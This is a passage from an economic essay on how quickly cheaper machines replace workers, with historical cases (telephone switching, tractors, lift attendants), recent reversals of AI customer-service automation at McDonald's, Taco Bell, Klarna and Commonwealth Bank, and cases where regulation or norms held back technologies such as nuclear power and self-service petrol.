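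To find out what happened to individual operators, Feigenbaum and Gross had to follow them from one census to the next. This is difficult because most women changed their surnames when they married, so the researchers used family trees that amateur genealogists had posted online. They traced about 27,000 operators over ten years and compared them with working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhoods.

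Operators whose city had converted were 8 percentage points less likely to be telephone operators ten years later, a fall of about a third. Many operators would have left the job anyway, since as many as 40 percent quit in a year. The change was hardest on women over 25, who were more likely to have made a career of operating. They were about 7 points less likely to have any job. Operators who found other work tended to end up in lower-paid occupations.

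The employment rate of young women who reached working age after the change did not fall, because more of them became secretaries or worked in restaurants. A machine can therefore replace people in a job without reducing employment, even when it harms those who held the job at the time.

For a long time, the displacement did not show up in national totals. Telephone companies employed about 135,000 operators in 1920, 182,000 in 1930 and 153,000 in 1940. The number was still higher after two decades of automation because the network had grown and machines did not yet handle every kind of call. Offices, hotels and other businesses employed another 41,000 operators on their own switchboards in 1940, up from 6,000 in 1920. According to Conversable Economist's *Telephone Switchboard Operators Rise and Fall* (2020), knowledgeable observers even in 1964 thought the decline of the 1950s was temporary.

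### Were farmers slow to buy tractors?

The tractor was a tool that needed a driver. It replaced horses directly and farm workers indirectly, by letting fewer people work the same land. American farms had more than 26 million horses and mules in 1920 and about 3 million in 1960. The number of farm workers fell from 11.7 million in 1910 to 6.0 million in 1960, though tractors were not the only cause.

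Many economic historians think farmers should have switched to tractors sooner. *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology* (Gross, 2017) summarises Sally Clarke's estimate that in 1929 a tractor was profitable on farms of more than 100 acres in the Corn Belt, the maize-growing part of the Midwest. Only about half of those farms had one. Clarke blamed debt and a shortage of cash, and argued that government lending and price supports overcame these obstacles in the 1930s.

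*Frictionless Technology Diffusion* (Manuelli and Seshadri, 2014) argues that changes in tractor quality and farm wages explain when farmers bought tractors, and that farmers were not slow to adopt them. Prices alone seem to support Clarke, since an average tractor cost about as much after inflation in the 1920s as in the 1940s and 1950s, when farmers bought them much faster. But the paper estimates that tractor quality more than doubled between 1920 and 1955. Horses also needed more labour than tractors did, so higher wages made tractors more attractive. Farm wages were flat until about 1930, fell by half by 1934, and then doubled between 1940 and 1950.

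Manuelli and Seshadri built a model in which farmers always choose the most profitable mix of horses, tractors and workers, with no debt problems, habits or ignorance to hold them back. Using actual prices, wages and tractor quality over time, the model closely reproduces the spread of the tractor from 1910 to 1960. It predicts about 30 percent too few tractors by the late 1950s if wages are held at their 1910 level, and far too few if tractor quality is held fixed.

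Manuelli and Seshadri's model shows that low wages and poor tractors could explain the delay, but it doesn't rule out other causes. They chose some of the model's values to match the number of tractors in 1910 and 1960, so only the years in between are a real test. They also assume that any farmer could rent a tractor by the hour. And in the model, horses disappear after 1940 much faster than they did on actual farms.

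According to Gross, a tractor's value to a farmer also depended on the crop. The Fordson, the first big commercial success, appeared in 1917 and worked well for wheat, but it sat too low to drive through growing rows of maize without crushing them. A 1922 study found that tractors of this kind could do 77 percent of the field work for common grains but only 38 percent for row crops. A maize farmer who bought one would have had to keep almost all the horses too, because the remaining work took four to six horses and five or six could run the whole farm.

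International Harvester solved the problem in 1925 with the Farmall, which had high clearance and adjustable wheels. Its executives had voted in 1921 to stop funding the project, which survived only because of special funding from the company's president. Tractors spread through the wheat states in the 1920s and the maize states in the 1930s, as this account predicts.

Gross's findings weaken Clarke's case. In 1929 the Farmall was only four years old, and 96 percent of the tractors the main manufacturers had built up to 1928 were of the older type. Some farmers who seemed to be ignoring a bargain may have been waiting for a tractor that suited their crops. Debt does not fit the pattern very well either, because Dakota farmers were among the first to buy tractors despite a collapse in wheat prices and a wave of foreclosures.

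### Farm size and the reaper

Clarke's 100 acres is an example of a threshold, an idea that the economic historian Paul David applied to farm machinery in 1966. David studied the reaper, a horse-drawn machine that cut grain, in the years before the American Civil War. A reaper cost as much on a small farm as on a large one. If owning it costs K a year and it saves s in harvest wages on each acre, it pays only on a farm with more than

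K/s acres

Suppose a reaper costs $25 a year and saves 50 cents an acre. It breaks even at 50 acres, so a farmer with 60 acres should buy one and a farmer with 40 should not. If higher wages raise the saving to 75 cents, the threshold drops to about 33 acres and both should buy. The reaper can spread because farms grow or wages rise, even if the machine stays the same. David stressed the growth of farms.

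The economic historian Alan Olmstead objected in 1975 that farmers often shared reapers or hired someone who owned one. Two neighbours with 30 acres each could pass the 50-acre threshold together. Reapers were also improving, and a farmer who had one could take on more land. Gross reports that tractor hiring was also common, and that nearly a third of the farms visited in a 1930 study had added land after getting a tractor.

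Olmstead's objection means that a size threshold explains less where people can easily share or rent a machine, because small users can adopt it without reaching the threshold. AT&T's threshold was harder to avoid, since a small town could not borrow another town's telephone exchange.

### Equipment that lasts for decades

Replacing equipment that still works is a different decision from buying equipment for the first time. Suppose an old machine costs $10 per unit of output, $4 to buy and $6 to run, while a new design costs $8 in total. A new firm should choose the new design. An existing firm has already spent the $4 and cannot get it back, so it compares $8 with $6 and sensibly keeps the old machine until it wears out or needs expensive repairs.

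Industries with durable equipment tend to change slowly. Manuelli and Seshadri collect several estimates of how long technologies took to go from 10 to 90 percent of their eventual use. Steam locomotives took 54 years, diesel locomotives 25, a type of high-pressure coal power plant more than 25, and a new kind of steel furnace more than 20. Hybrid maize took only 4 to 12 years. Farmers buy seed every season, so they have no old stock to wear out.

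The comparison does not isolate the effect of durability, because hybrid maize also required few other changes on the farm. Diesel locomotives improved greatly after the first American one appeared in 1924, and they needed fewer workers just as wages were rising. Across a wider group of 21 innovations, the average was 15 years.

### Lifts without attendants

Early passenger lifts needed an attendant to control the speed, stop level with the floor and work the doors. The first lifts without attendants appeared in the 1890s and 1900s, in private houses and small apartment buildings, according to Elevator World's *The History of Operatorless Elevators*. Attendants were still common in 1950, and people often cite this half-century gap as an example of the public refusing to trust a machine.

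Early automatic elevators were not much use in a busy building. Lee Gray, the architectural historian who wrote that history, explains that they answered only one call at a time, so everyone else had to wait for the passenger to finish. They also had to travel slowly to stop in the right place. The manufacturer Otis largely solved these problems by 1925 with "collective control", which stored calls and picked up everyone going the same way. But passengers still had to open and close the doors by hand, and owners seldom used the version without an attendant where traffic was heavy.

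Push-button lifts clearly saved money in quieter buildings. An Otis engineer estimated in 1927 that running two lifts day and night took four attendants, at a total cost of about $4,000 a year. Some owners compromised by using an attendant at rush hour and push buttons for the rest of the day.

Large offices got operatorless lifts later. The Health Care Blog quotes the engineer Stephen Nichols, who dates automatic doors to 1948 and the first operatorless lift to 1950, though he must mean the modern kind. Elevator World's *1950s Innovations in Elevator Cab Design* dates the operatorless lift to around 1953. Attendants then disappeared quickly. Real Time 1960s' *Elevator Man Headed for Extinction* (1963) cites a union president's figures, which show New York's lift operators falling from 35,000 in 1950 to 10,000 in 1963. If the number fell by the same percentage each year, half were gone by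 about 1957. Quartz's *Over the last 60 years automation has totally eliminated just one US occupation* reports the economist James Bessen's later finding that automation had eliminated only one of the 270 occupations in the 1950 census, that of lift operator.

In the popular story, a strike brought about the switch to driverless lifts. WFDD's radio report *Remembering When Driverless Elevators Drew Skepticism* says that people who walked into a driverless lift would walk straight out to look for the operator. Then, in 1945, a strike by New York's operators kept one and a half million office workers from their jobs. Building owners demanded a change, and the industry tried to reassure the public with a soothing recorded voice and advertisements showing children and grandmothers using lifts.

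New York still had 35,000 operators five years after the 1945 strike, which does not fit a sudden change of mind that year. The big decline came only after automatic doors and the modern operatorless lift were available, and better machines would explain that timing without any strike. Passengers also remained afraid. The 1963 report describes young women who would not step into an empty lift until half a dozen other people had got in, though about 25,000 of the operators' jobs had already gone by then.

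The strike may still have mattered, but more to owners than to passengers. It showed owners that attendants could keep tenants out of their offices by walking out, and the risk of another strike added to the cost of keeping attendants. Distrust probably also delayed automatic lifts in some buildings, since an owner saved nothing if tenants refused to use the lift. Elevator World's *The Same as It Was* says that attendants stayed on partly because passengers found them reassuring. In New York, though, most attendants' jobs disappeared while some passengers were still nervous.

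### How long the lags were

For each case, the table gives two counts of years. The longer starts at the first working machine or commercial success, and the shorter starts when the machine was plausibly cheaper with all costs included.

| Case | Long count | Lag once plausibly cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone switching, AT&T | 89 years, 1889–1978 | About 19 years from 1917 to half of all telephones |
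| Tractors in the United States | About 43 years, from the Fordson to the near-disappearance of farm horses by 1960 | Roughly none by Manuelli and Seshadri's account, a decade or more by Clarke's |
| Lift attendants in New York | 60 years or more, from the 1890s | Probably under 13 years from 1950 in busy buildings |

People who say that automation is slow usually have the long counts in mind. Most of the extra years in those counts, compared with the shorter ones, are years when the machine was worse, did only part of the job, or suited only a few users.

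The claim that cheaper machines replace people "always and soon" still fails. At the end of 1937, twenty years after AT&T's engineers recommended dial service for large cities, 44 of the 164 American cities with more than 50,000 people had no dial service. Twenty years is the outer limit of RethinkX's forecast for robots in every sector. Dial equipment may not yet have been cheaper in some of those 44 cities. But if that explains the delay, the forecast needs a separate date for every town, farm and building, and the price at which a machine first becomes cheaper than a person somewhere is little help in predicting when most people will lose the work.

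The "always in the end" version of the claim fits these cases much better. Operators no longer connect ordinary local calls, horses no longer pull most American ploughs, and lift passengers press the buttons themselves, so none of these cases refutes both versions of the claim.

The closest case to a counterexample is a small one. New York kept attendants in the automatic lifts at several deep subway stations into the 2010s, long after other lifts had lost theirs, mainly because passengers felt safer with someone there. That is far too long to be reasonably explained as a delay in adoption. But the attendants were no longer doing the work that the machine had taken over. The city was paying them to keep passengers company, which no cheaper machine yet did.

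## Automation that was introduced and then withdrawn

AT&T spent years deciding whether automatic exchanges would save it money. A company that has used a machine and then brought people back knows from experience what the machine costs, so its decision ought to be better evidence of that cost than a forecast. Since 2024, several large companies that used AI to deal with customers have publicly reversed that automation. No law forced them to, though one was facing a case at a workplace tribunal.

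### Taking orders at the drive-through

In 2021 McDonald's began testing an IBM system that took spoken orders from customers in their cars, and more than 100 restaurants came to use it. According to The Washington Times (2024), the company told its franchisees, the independent owners who run most of its restaurants, in June 2024 that it would switch the system off by 26 July. ABC News' *McDonald's is ending its test run of AI-powered drive-thrus with IBM* mentions scores of complaints, many from people who posted videos of the system misunderstanding them.

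Workers went back to taking all the orders at those restaurants, which were only about 1 percent of the chain's 13,600 American locations. *McDonald's gives drive-thru voice AI another shot*, a column in the trade magazine Restaurant Business, argues that a single system will have trouble handling the range of dialects and ordering habits across so many places.

McDonald's never said it was giving up on the idea. Its memo spoke of "successes to date" and of exploring other voice systems, as Morris (2024), in *McDonald’s just fired its drive-thru AI and is turning to humans instead*, reported. By June 2026 it was testing a new system, built with Google and nicknamed Archy, at five restaurants. One franchisee said that 90 percent of orders had gone through without human help, according to ABC News' *McDonald's testing new AI ordering technology at some drive-thrus* (2026). The company plans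 to start an American rollout in 2027. It says that Archy is more than 90 percent accurate and will free at least 50 labour hours a week in each restaurant, figures that PYMNTS's *McDonald’s Puts AI in Charge of the Drive-Thru* (2026) notes nobody has audited. (The two 90 percent figures measure different things, since an order can go through without help and still be wrong.)

Taco Bell made a smaller retreat from AI ordering. It had the system in about 100 restaurants in 2024 and more than 500 by August 2025, when videos of the AI's mistakes spread online. The BBC's *Taco Bell rethinks AI drive-through after man orders 18,000 waters* describes one in which a customer seemed to crash the system by asking for 18,000 cups of water. The chain then advised its restaurants to monitor the AI closely and to use staff alongside it at busy times, according to Restaurant Technology News' *How Taco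 Bell's AI Drive-Thru Became a Viral Sensation* (2025).

FER's *Taco Bell Expands Voice AI at US Drive-Thrus* reports that less than a year later the technology was in more than 890 Taco Bell restaurants across 38 states. Restaurant Dive reports that Taco Bell has worked with the supplier Omilia since 2023, and that in 2025 its parent company also put a system developed with Nvidia into about 500 restaurants. The 890 restaurants use Omilia's software, so Taco Bell may have expanded that system after being disappointed with the Nvidia one.

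### What a wrong order costs

In a 2025 study by Intouch Insight, AI drive-throughs got 83 percent of orders right, against an industry benchmark of 87 percent, and were about 21 seconds faster. Tech Times UK's *McDonald's Gives AI Another Shot* (2026) cites the study to show why accuracy remains a problem.

Four more wrong orders in every hundred may not sound like much. But suppose a restaurant takes 5,000 drive-through orders a week and pays its staff $15 an hour. Saving 50 hours of labour is then worth $750 a week. The machine also gets 200 more orders wrong, so the saving disappears if each mistake costs more than

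$750 / 200 = $3.75

in remade food, staff time and lost goodwill. The order volume and the wage are invented, and the sum leaves out the value of faster service. It also leaves out extra sales, which Restaurant Business says the machines produce because they always suggest another item. Even so, an accuracy gap of four points could cancel most of the benefit. If Archy's accuracy really is above that of the average human order-taker, the errors become a second saving instead, but Tech Times UK warns that the company's figure and the study's are not directly comparable.

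The machine saves the least labor when the restaurant is most short-staffed, because it needs help more often at busy times. If 60 cars an hour come through at lunch and the machine needs help with one order in three, somebody has to step in every three minutes, so the restaurant more or less needs a person on the headset. At ten cars an hour, somebody has to step in only about every 18 minutes, which an employee who is packing bags can manage. Taco Bell's advice to bring in staff at busy times makes sense on these numbers.

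A pilot program can easily miss problems like these because customers treat a machine differently from a person, and some try to break it. A drive-through employee would have dismissed an order for 18,000 cups of water, so Taco Bell could have studied years of employees' mistakes without finding this kind of mistake.

### Klarna kept its AI

The most famous reversal is that of Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments. It froze hiring in 2023 and set out to replace as many employees as it could. According to Gizmodo, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, was boasting by 2024 that the workforce had fallen from 3,800 to 2,000 through attrition, not layoffs. In February 2024 Klarna announced that its AI customer service assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents and would improve that year's profit by an estimated $40 million.

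In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that the AI approach had led to "lower quality" and that Klarna was recruiting people again (Fortune, 2025). He now wanted customers to know that they could always reach a person. Klarna had underestimated the cost of poor service, which is hard to measure because an unhappy customer may pay some other way next time without ever complaining.

Klarna gave much less work back to people than the headlines implied. Its customers had never had to rely on AI alone, since several thousand human agents still worked for the company, according to heise online's *After AI offensive*. McKay, in *Klarna Dials Back its AI Customer Service Strategy*, reports that Klarna was testing an "Uber-type" arrangement of flexible remote work that would eventually replace its outsourced agents, so the new recruits were not mainly there to take work away from the AI.

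Klarna's AI assistant seems to have taken on more work after the reversal. *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*, a note from the investment research company Sacra, puts its workload at the equivalent of more than 850 full-time agents by early 2026, about 20 percent above the 2024 figure. In November 2026, Klarna announced another assistant for shopping, returns and restaurant bookings (*From returns to restaurant bookings*, 2026).

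Klarna had probably overstated the original achievement as well. Sacra reports that the assistant handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, about two-thirds of all chats. Divided among 700 agents, that is nearly 3,300 conversations each, or roughly 150 per working day, at about three minutes per conversation. The estimate is rough because human agents can run several chats at once, but it suggests that the AI was getting the quick questions, so its share of the work may have been well below two-thirds.

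### Forty-five jobs at Commonwealth Bank

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 jobs. It planned to replace 45 of them with a voice bot on its customer enquiries line, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week. People Matters' *Commonwealth Bank of Australia reverses plan to cut 45 customer service roles* reports that the union disputed this, and Digital Watch's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after union pressure* adds that staff said their workloads were rising.

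In August the bank admitted that it had made an error. It told HRD that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the jobs were not redundant (*CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*). It apologised to the 45 employees and let them choose whether to stay, move to another job in the bank or leave.

The bank's own figure should perhaps have raised doubts. A reduction of 2,000 calls a week, divided among 45 people, is about 44 calls each, or nine a day. If an agent can answer 40 calls a day (an assumed but ordinary number), ten people could handle 2,000 calls a week. The bank may have been counting on further reductions, or on other savings it did not publish. In terms of the adoption inequality, it seems to have underestimated s, which includes the human work that remains once the machine is running.

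This is weaker evidence about costs than the restaurant cases, because the bank was under legal pressure. The Finance Sector Union had taken it to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, and said the next hearing was due on 25 August. No ruling forced the bank to keep the staff, but it might have defended the cuts for longer without the case. The bank also reversed only the job cuts, not its adoption of the bot.

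| Company | Cost it underestimated | Work that went back to people | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| McDonald's | Errors | All ordering at just over 100 test restaurants | New system, with an American rollout due from 2027 |
| Taco Bell | Errors and supervision | An unpublished share, mainly at busy times | AI ordering in more than 890 restaurants by June 2026 |
| Klarna | Poor service | An unpublished share, probably small | AI doing more work by early 2026 than in 2024 |
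| Commonwealth Bank | Human work that remained | 45 jobs, half of the planned cuts | Staff offered their jobs back in August 2025 |

### Do the reversals refute the claim?

None of the four cases is a strict counterexample, because the companies reversed their plans after discovering costs they had left out. If anything, they behaved as the inequality predicts. The reversals do weaken cruder forecasts that a job will disappear, based only on comparing the price of the software with a wage. The four companies appear to have made roughly that mistake, even though they had far better information than any outside forecaster.

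These withdrawals may instead have been early failures on the way to adoption, and so far that reading fits the restaurants well. Only McDonald's removed its machine completely, and it has since built another. Wendy's and White Castle did not stop when McDonald's did. Both were continuing with their own systems in 2024, and Wendy's was still expanding its own in October 2026, according to Betz (2026), in *Chick-fil-A rules out AI drive-thru ordering*. Checkers & Rally's, a smaller burger chain, now takes 1.1 million drive-through orders a month by AI. The orders that need staff to step in have fallen by half since January, according to PYMNTS's *Checkers & Rally’s AI Cuts Crew Handoffs in Half* (2026).

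AT&T also decided against automatic exchanges after its first tests, then changed its mind in 1917. If McDonald's keeps to its plan, its pause will have lasted about three years.

Reversals also get far more attention than machines that work. "We only talk about technology when it doesn't work," says the Cornell professor Alex Susskind in *Who’s taking your fast food order?* (Sataua, 2026). Few people outside Scandinavia will have heard that Lunar, an online bank, completes 80 percent of its customer service sessions without a human. Lunar's technology chief says in *Kunderna gillar AI:s bemötande bättre än det mänskliga* (Andersen, 2026) that 70 percent of those sessions get the top rating, a better result than when people handled every session. The comparison somewhat favors the AI, since the sessions it finishes alone are presumably easier.

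Some failures also go unpublicized. An IBM survey cited by Fortune found that only about one in four AI projects delivers the promised return, and a company that lets a disappointing pilot lapse has no reason to announce it. The number of famous reversals is therefore a poor guide to how often automation fails, and could overstate or understate it.

### How to tell a setback from a limit

Like "always in the end", the early-failure reading is testable only if somebody says what should happen next, and by when.

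The reason for a withdrawal can suggest whether the automation will return. Engineers should be able to reduce misheard orders with each new version. But if customers still want a person when the machine gets everything right, better software will not help much. The complaints about McDonald's system were mostly about fixable errors. Klarna's are harder to classify, because "lower quality" could mean wrong answers or that people dislike talking to a machine about money.

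How often staff have to help the machine is better evidence of whether it will replace them than the number of restaurants or banks that use it. If staff have to step in on 20 percent of orders one year, 10 percent the next and 5 percent the year after, the machine is on its way to doing the job alone. If the figure stays at 10 percent for five years, the restaurant may always need somebody within earshot, and the machine will have become a tool for staff rather than a replacement. Checkers & Rally's has reported one halving, which fits the first pattern but isn't enough to establish it.

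Financial support can also make adoption figures misleading. McDonald's is supporting its franchisees with $8.5 billion through 2036 for rent relief, building work and technology. A franchisee who installs Archy with this support has not shown that the machine is worth its full cost. The evidence would be stronger if franchisees kept it after the support ended and cut the 50 hours a week from their payrolls. McDonald's says it wants to free employees for other work, so restaurants may not cut those hours.

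Jonathan Maze, the editor of Restaurant Business, told ABC News that one can imagine no human taking orders at McDonald's in five or ten years. On that timeline, the view that the IBM test failed because it came too early can be checked by about 2036. If people still take most McDonald's orders then, and no law has prevented the change, that view will be hard to defend.

Chick-fil-A tests the claim differently, by refusing to automate. Its chief executive, Andrew Cathy, has ruled out replacing the people who take drive-through orders because he thinks their hospitality matters too much. If competition works as Dafoe describes, the chain should eventually lose customers to cheaper rivals or automate after all. But its order-takers often stand outside with tablets and direct the queue, which Susskind thinks makes the wait easier to bear. If the chain prospers for another decade, a defender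 of the claim could reasonably answer that its staff were doing a different job from the one the machine could do, and were worth what they cost.

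## What bans, regulators and social norms have held back

Chick-fil-A keeps people taking orders because its chief executive wants them there. Many other employers don't have that choice, because a law, a regulator, a union contract or general disapproval prevents them from replacing people with machines. The claim that cheaper machines always replace people makes an exception only for government bans, so it would count against the claim if weaker obstacles could stop a worthwhile technology. How much the exception matters depends on how long bans last. Barnett and colleagues think bans only delay replacement.

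### Three technologies worth a great deal of money

AI Impacts, which published Grace's essay, has collected other cases of technological restraint. Its researcher Jeffrey Heninger studied nuclear power, geoengineering and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Like poison gas and supersonic airliners, these would not replace workers, but they can show whether disapproval and regulation can hold back something valuable. The estimates below come from AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*.

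| Technology | Estimated value given up | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups who oppose experiments |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Political decisions, often after protests or accidents |
| Challenge trials for COVID-19 vaccines | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives | Ethics boards |

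Geoengineering of the kind discussed here sprays fine particles into the stratosphere to reflect some sunlight and cool the planet. Heninger's *Resisted Technological Temptation* (AI Impacts, 2023) puts the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year, and even on the least favourable figures the world would gain about a hundred times what it spent. No treaty specifically forbids it. Heninger describes opposition to scientific papers, outdoor experiments and use. Until 2006 researchers treated the subject as off limits and published only one or two papers on it a year. Then Paul Crutzen, a Nobel-winning atmospheric chemist, wrote about it, and by 2009 the number had passed 50 a year. Researchers have since proposed two outdoor experiments of this kind, and neither went ahead. Governments will not consider using the method without experiments, and opponents object to experiments partly because nobody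 has shown the method to be safe.

The taboo is now weakening. More than 250 people from six continents met in Reykjavik in October 2026 for a three-day summit on geoengineering, according to Heatmap News' *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026). A few years earlier, hundreds of researchers had called for an end to public funding of such work. Stardust, a start-up developing reflective particles, has raised $75 million and hopes to sell to governments (Young, *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*, 2026). Lazard's *Planetary Power* (2026) argues that countries and companies increasingly pursue geoengineering for strategic advantage. If so, the competition that Dafoe describes may be starting to weaken the taboo.

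Others see less danger of a race. *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (Salata Institute, 2026) reports research suggesting that rogue actors are unlikely to seize control of the climate. *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question* (Gruener, 2026) points out that six decades after the first papers on sunlight reflection, nobody can say whether the world could ever use it responsibly.

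Disapproval among scientists held back research for decades without a ban. But the benefits were still far off then, and the disapproval has weakened as the planet has warmed. Barnett and colleagues already allow for technologies whose benefits take many decades to arrive.

### Did regulation make nuclear power expensive?

Heninger's *Resisted Technological Temptation* (AI Impacts, 2023) compares countries that made opposite choices about nuclear power. France gets about 70 percent of its electricity from reactors. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster, and again in 2011, after Fukushima, when 94 percent of voters rejected a plan for new reactors. The United States never banned nuclear power, but regulators kept tightening the safety rules, sometimes while a plant was under construction. Reactors begun there in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to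 build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much.

To estimate what Americans lost, Heninger starts from a cost of $150 per megawatt-hour for new nuclear power, of which construction makes up 80 percent. South Korea builds reactors for about a quarter of the American price. At Korean construction costs, American nuclear power would cost

150 × (0.20 + 0.80/4) = $60 per megawatt-hour

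Coal costs $70 to $160 on the same basis. Heninger estimates that nuclear power would save $20 per megawatt-hour over coal. If a fifth of American electricity, about 800 million megawatt-hours a year, switched from coal to nuclear, the country would save $16 billion a year, or 4 percent of its electricity bill. Cleaner air would also prevent about 20,000 deaths a year.

Nuclear power has less of an advantage over natural gas than over coal. Gas costs $40 to $70, so the direct saving is roughly zero, and the number of deaths avoided falls to about 2,000. Between 2010 and 2022, coal's share of American electricity fell from 45 to 20 percent with hardly any new reactors, as gas and wind grew. New wind and large solar farms cost less than $60 in most of the estimates Heninger uses, although they don't produce power at all hours. Noahpinion's *Let go of the nuclear retrofuture* argues that nuclear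 power got no worse after 1980, but that solar power and batteries improved enormously.

In AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, Rick Korzekwa draws together Heninger's cases and notes that new technologies usually get cheaper by a constant fraction each time total production doubles. Nuclear power seems to have followed this pattern until about 1970, when regulation and public opposition began to reduce the number of new plants. With fewer plants, engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply.

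Suppose each doubling of total production cuts a technology's cost by 20 percent. After five doublings, it costs about a third of what it did at the start. If regulators stop it after one doubling, it still costs 80 percent of the original, about two and a half times what it would have cost after five. Someone who compares prices forty years later may conclude that the technology failed on cost. Old cases are therefore harder to test, because a restriction can prevent a cost advantage from ever appearing.

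It is hard to say how much of nuclear power's cost arose this way. According to AIER (2026), an American free-market think tank, American subsidies introduced in 2005 led to four new reactor projects. Builders abandoned two of the reactors, and the other two entered service in 2023 and 2024 after long delays and large cost overruns. AIER blames both government policy and the complexity of the technology.

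Germany offers a cleaner test because its reactors were already built, so nobody had to guess their construction costs. Heninger cites an estimate that closing half of them added $1.6 billion in operating costs, $1.8 billion in climate damage and 1,100 deaths from air pollution each year. It also avoided about $0.2 billion a year in nuclear waste and accident risk. Germany shut its last reactors in April 2023. This shows that a government can give up a cheaper option it already has, but Germany did so by law, so the case falls under the inevitability claim's exception. Other countries have changed their minds, including Belgium, which repealed its own phase-out law in 2025.

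### Ethics boards and vaccine trials

In a challenge trial, researchers give volunteers a vaccine or a placebo and then infect them, which gives an answer much sooner than waiting for some participants to catch the disease, as in an ordinary trial (Steuwer 2024, *The Challenge for Coronavirus Vaccine Testing*). The Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* cites an estimate that such trials could have brought COVID-19 vaccines into use one to eight months earlier, saving between 720,000 and 5.76 million years of life. An earlier licence would have saved fewer people if manufacturers couldn't also have produced the doses earlier.

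The first COVID-19 challenge trial began only after regulators had approved several vaccines. Such trials are legal but rare. According to PharmaVoice, about 30 start each year, 2 percent of all trials for infectious diseases. The main obstacle is the ethics boards that must approve medical research. The American boards grew out of a 1974 law that followed the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left hundreds of black men with syphilis untreated for decades.

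Korzekwa thinks boards and regulators are so cautious because they are blamed when something they approve goes wrong, get little credit when it goes well, and aren't held responsible for what they fail to approve. Suppose a trial has a 1 percent chance of killing a volunteer and a 50 percent chance of saving 1,000 lives. On average, it would kill 0.01 people and save 500. But a board that expects blame for the death and little credit for the lives saved has good reason to refuse.

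Memorable disasters strengthen this caution. Opponents still cite Tuskegee against challenge trials and Fukushima against nuclear power. Korzekwa warns that this doesn't prove the disasters caused the opposition, because people who already oppose a technology for other reasons would also cite its worst accident. Germany is better evidence that accidents themselves matter. Angela Merkel's government had reversed an earlier plan to phase out nuclear power and changed course only after Fukushima.

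### Who would have gained?

Korzekwa's main doubt about all three cases is that perhaps nobody was very tempted. Hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars were at stake for the world, but no single company or government could have collected most of that money. He can't tell whether the real incentive was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion.

By Heninger's figures, geoengineering might gain the world $1 trillion a year or more, but a large country acting alone would gain only about $10 billion. That country would also have to answer to every other country for any drought that followed. A coastal city could build sea walls for about what geoengineering would cost, or less, and an oil company would gain little after the backlash.

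The other cases have the same weakness to different degrees. Pfizer and Moderna had more demand for their vaccines than they could meet, so it isn't clear that they would have earned much more by starting two months earlier. The health benefits of nuclear power go to the public, and a utility can't bill people for cleaner air. However, utilities could have kept some of the savings on electricity, and governments spend large sums on public health, so there was some temptation to use nuclear power.

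These three cases mostly fail the second of the six conditions for displacement, that whoever decides gains from the saving. An employer who replaces a worker with a cheaper machine normally keeps the money saved on wages. The cases are therefore good evidence that norms and cautious regulators can stop something that would benefit the public, but much weaker evidence that they can stop an employer from saving money. Rules that protect a particular job from a machine are a closer test of that.

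### Why drivers in New Jersey don't pump their own petrol

In the late 1940s Irving Reingold opened a self-service petrol station in Hackensack, New Jersey, and charged less than his rivals. According to Monmouth University's *The Pumping Predicament*, his rivals first tried to intimidate him, and somebody shot at his station from a passing car. When that failed, they lobbied for a ban on self-service, which the state passed in 1949. CBS News reports that the official reason was fire risk, which was more plausible then because early pumps were harder to use safely.

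Self-service pumps let a station sell petrol without paying an attendant, although the driver, unpaid, does the work rather than a machine. States regulated the same pump differently, which makes this an unusually good natural experiment. *The Impact Of Self-Service Bans In The Retail Gasoline Market* (Johnson and Romeo, 2000) reports that 23 states prohibited self-service in 1968. By 1992 only New Jersey and Oregon still did, and nearly 80 percent of petrol sold in America was self-service. Where the law allowed it, the cheaper option took over most of the work within about a generation.

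This record also gives a rough measure of how long such bans last. If 21 of 23 disappeared over 24 years at a steady rate, that rate was

ln(23/2) / 24 ≈ 0.10 a year

which means half of the bans would go about every seven years. At that rate, a ban still standing in 1992 had only about a 5 percent chance of lasting another 30 years. Both did. The bans in New Jersey and Oregon were evidently sturdier than the rest, probably because residents had come to like them. In a Rutgers University poll cited by News 12 New Jersey's *New Oregon law leaves New Jersey as final state*, 73 percent of New Jersey residents did not want to pump their own petrol.

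The ban is also cheap for each person who pays for it. Johnson and Romeo found that it added 3 to 5 cents a gallon to what stations charge above their own costs. The economist Vitor Melo studied Oregon, which began allowing self-service in its rural counties in 2018. Comparing those counties with the rest of the state before and after the change, Melo (2024), in *Self‐service bans and gasoline prices*, estimated the effect of the ban. In a brief for the Cato Institute, he put the fall in price at 4.4 cents a gallon. An average American driver uses 656 gallons a year, so the ban costs

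656 × $0.044 ≈ $29 a year

or 66 cents for a 15-gallon tank. Plenty of people would pay that to stay in the car when it rains. Melo expects a larger saving in New Jersey, where wages are higher.

The Knee Center's *The Odd Staying Power of NJ Filling Station Attendants* (2026) estimates that about 7,000 attendants work in New Jersey for around $16 an hour. If they all worked full time, their wages would come to about $233 million a year, or roughly $25 for each resident. Few voters will campaign to save $25, but the 7,000 attendants have a strong interest in keeping their jobs. Supporters of the ban on self-service also wanted to protect small stations, but Johnson and Romeo found that it gave them little protection.

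Oregon ended its ban on self-service fuel in August 2023, after 72 years. A shortage of workers during the pandemic helped change lawmakers' minds (Selsky, 2023, *‘It’s about time’*). One station owner told them he couldn't find enough attendants even though he offered insurance, paid leave and a pension. The repeal was partial, because a station can't have more self-service pumps than attended ones and must charge the same price at both. Drivers save no money by pumping their own fuel, so we can't yet tell from Oregon how many people would pay extra for an attendant.

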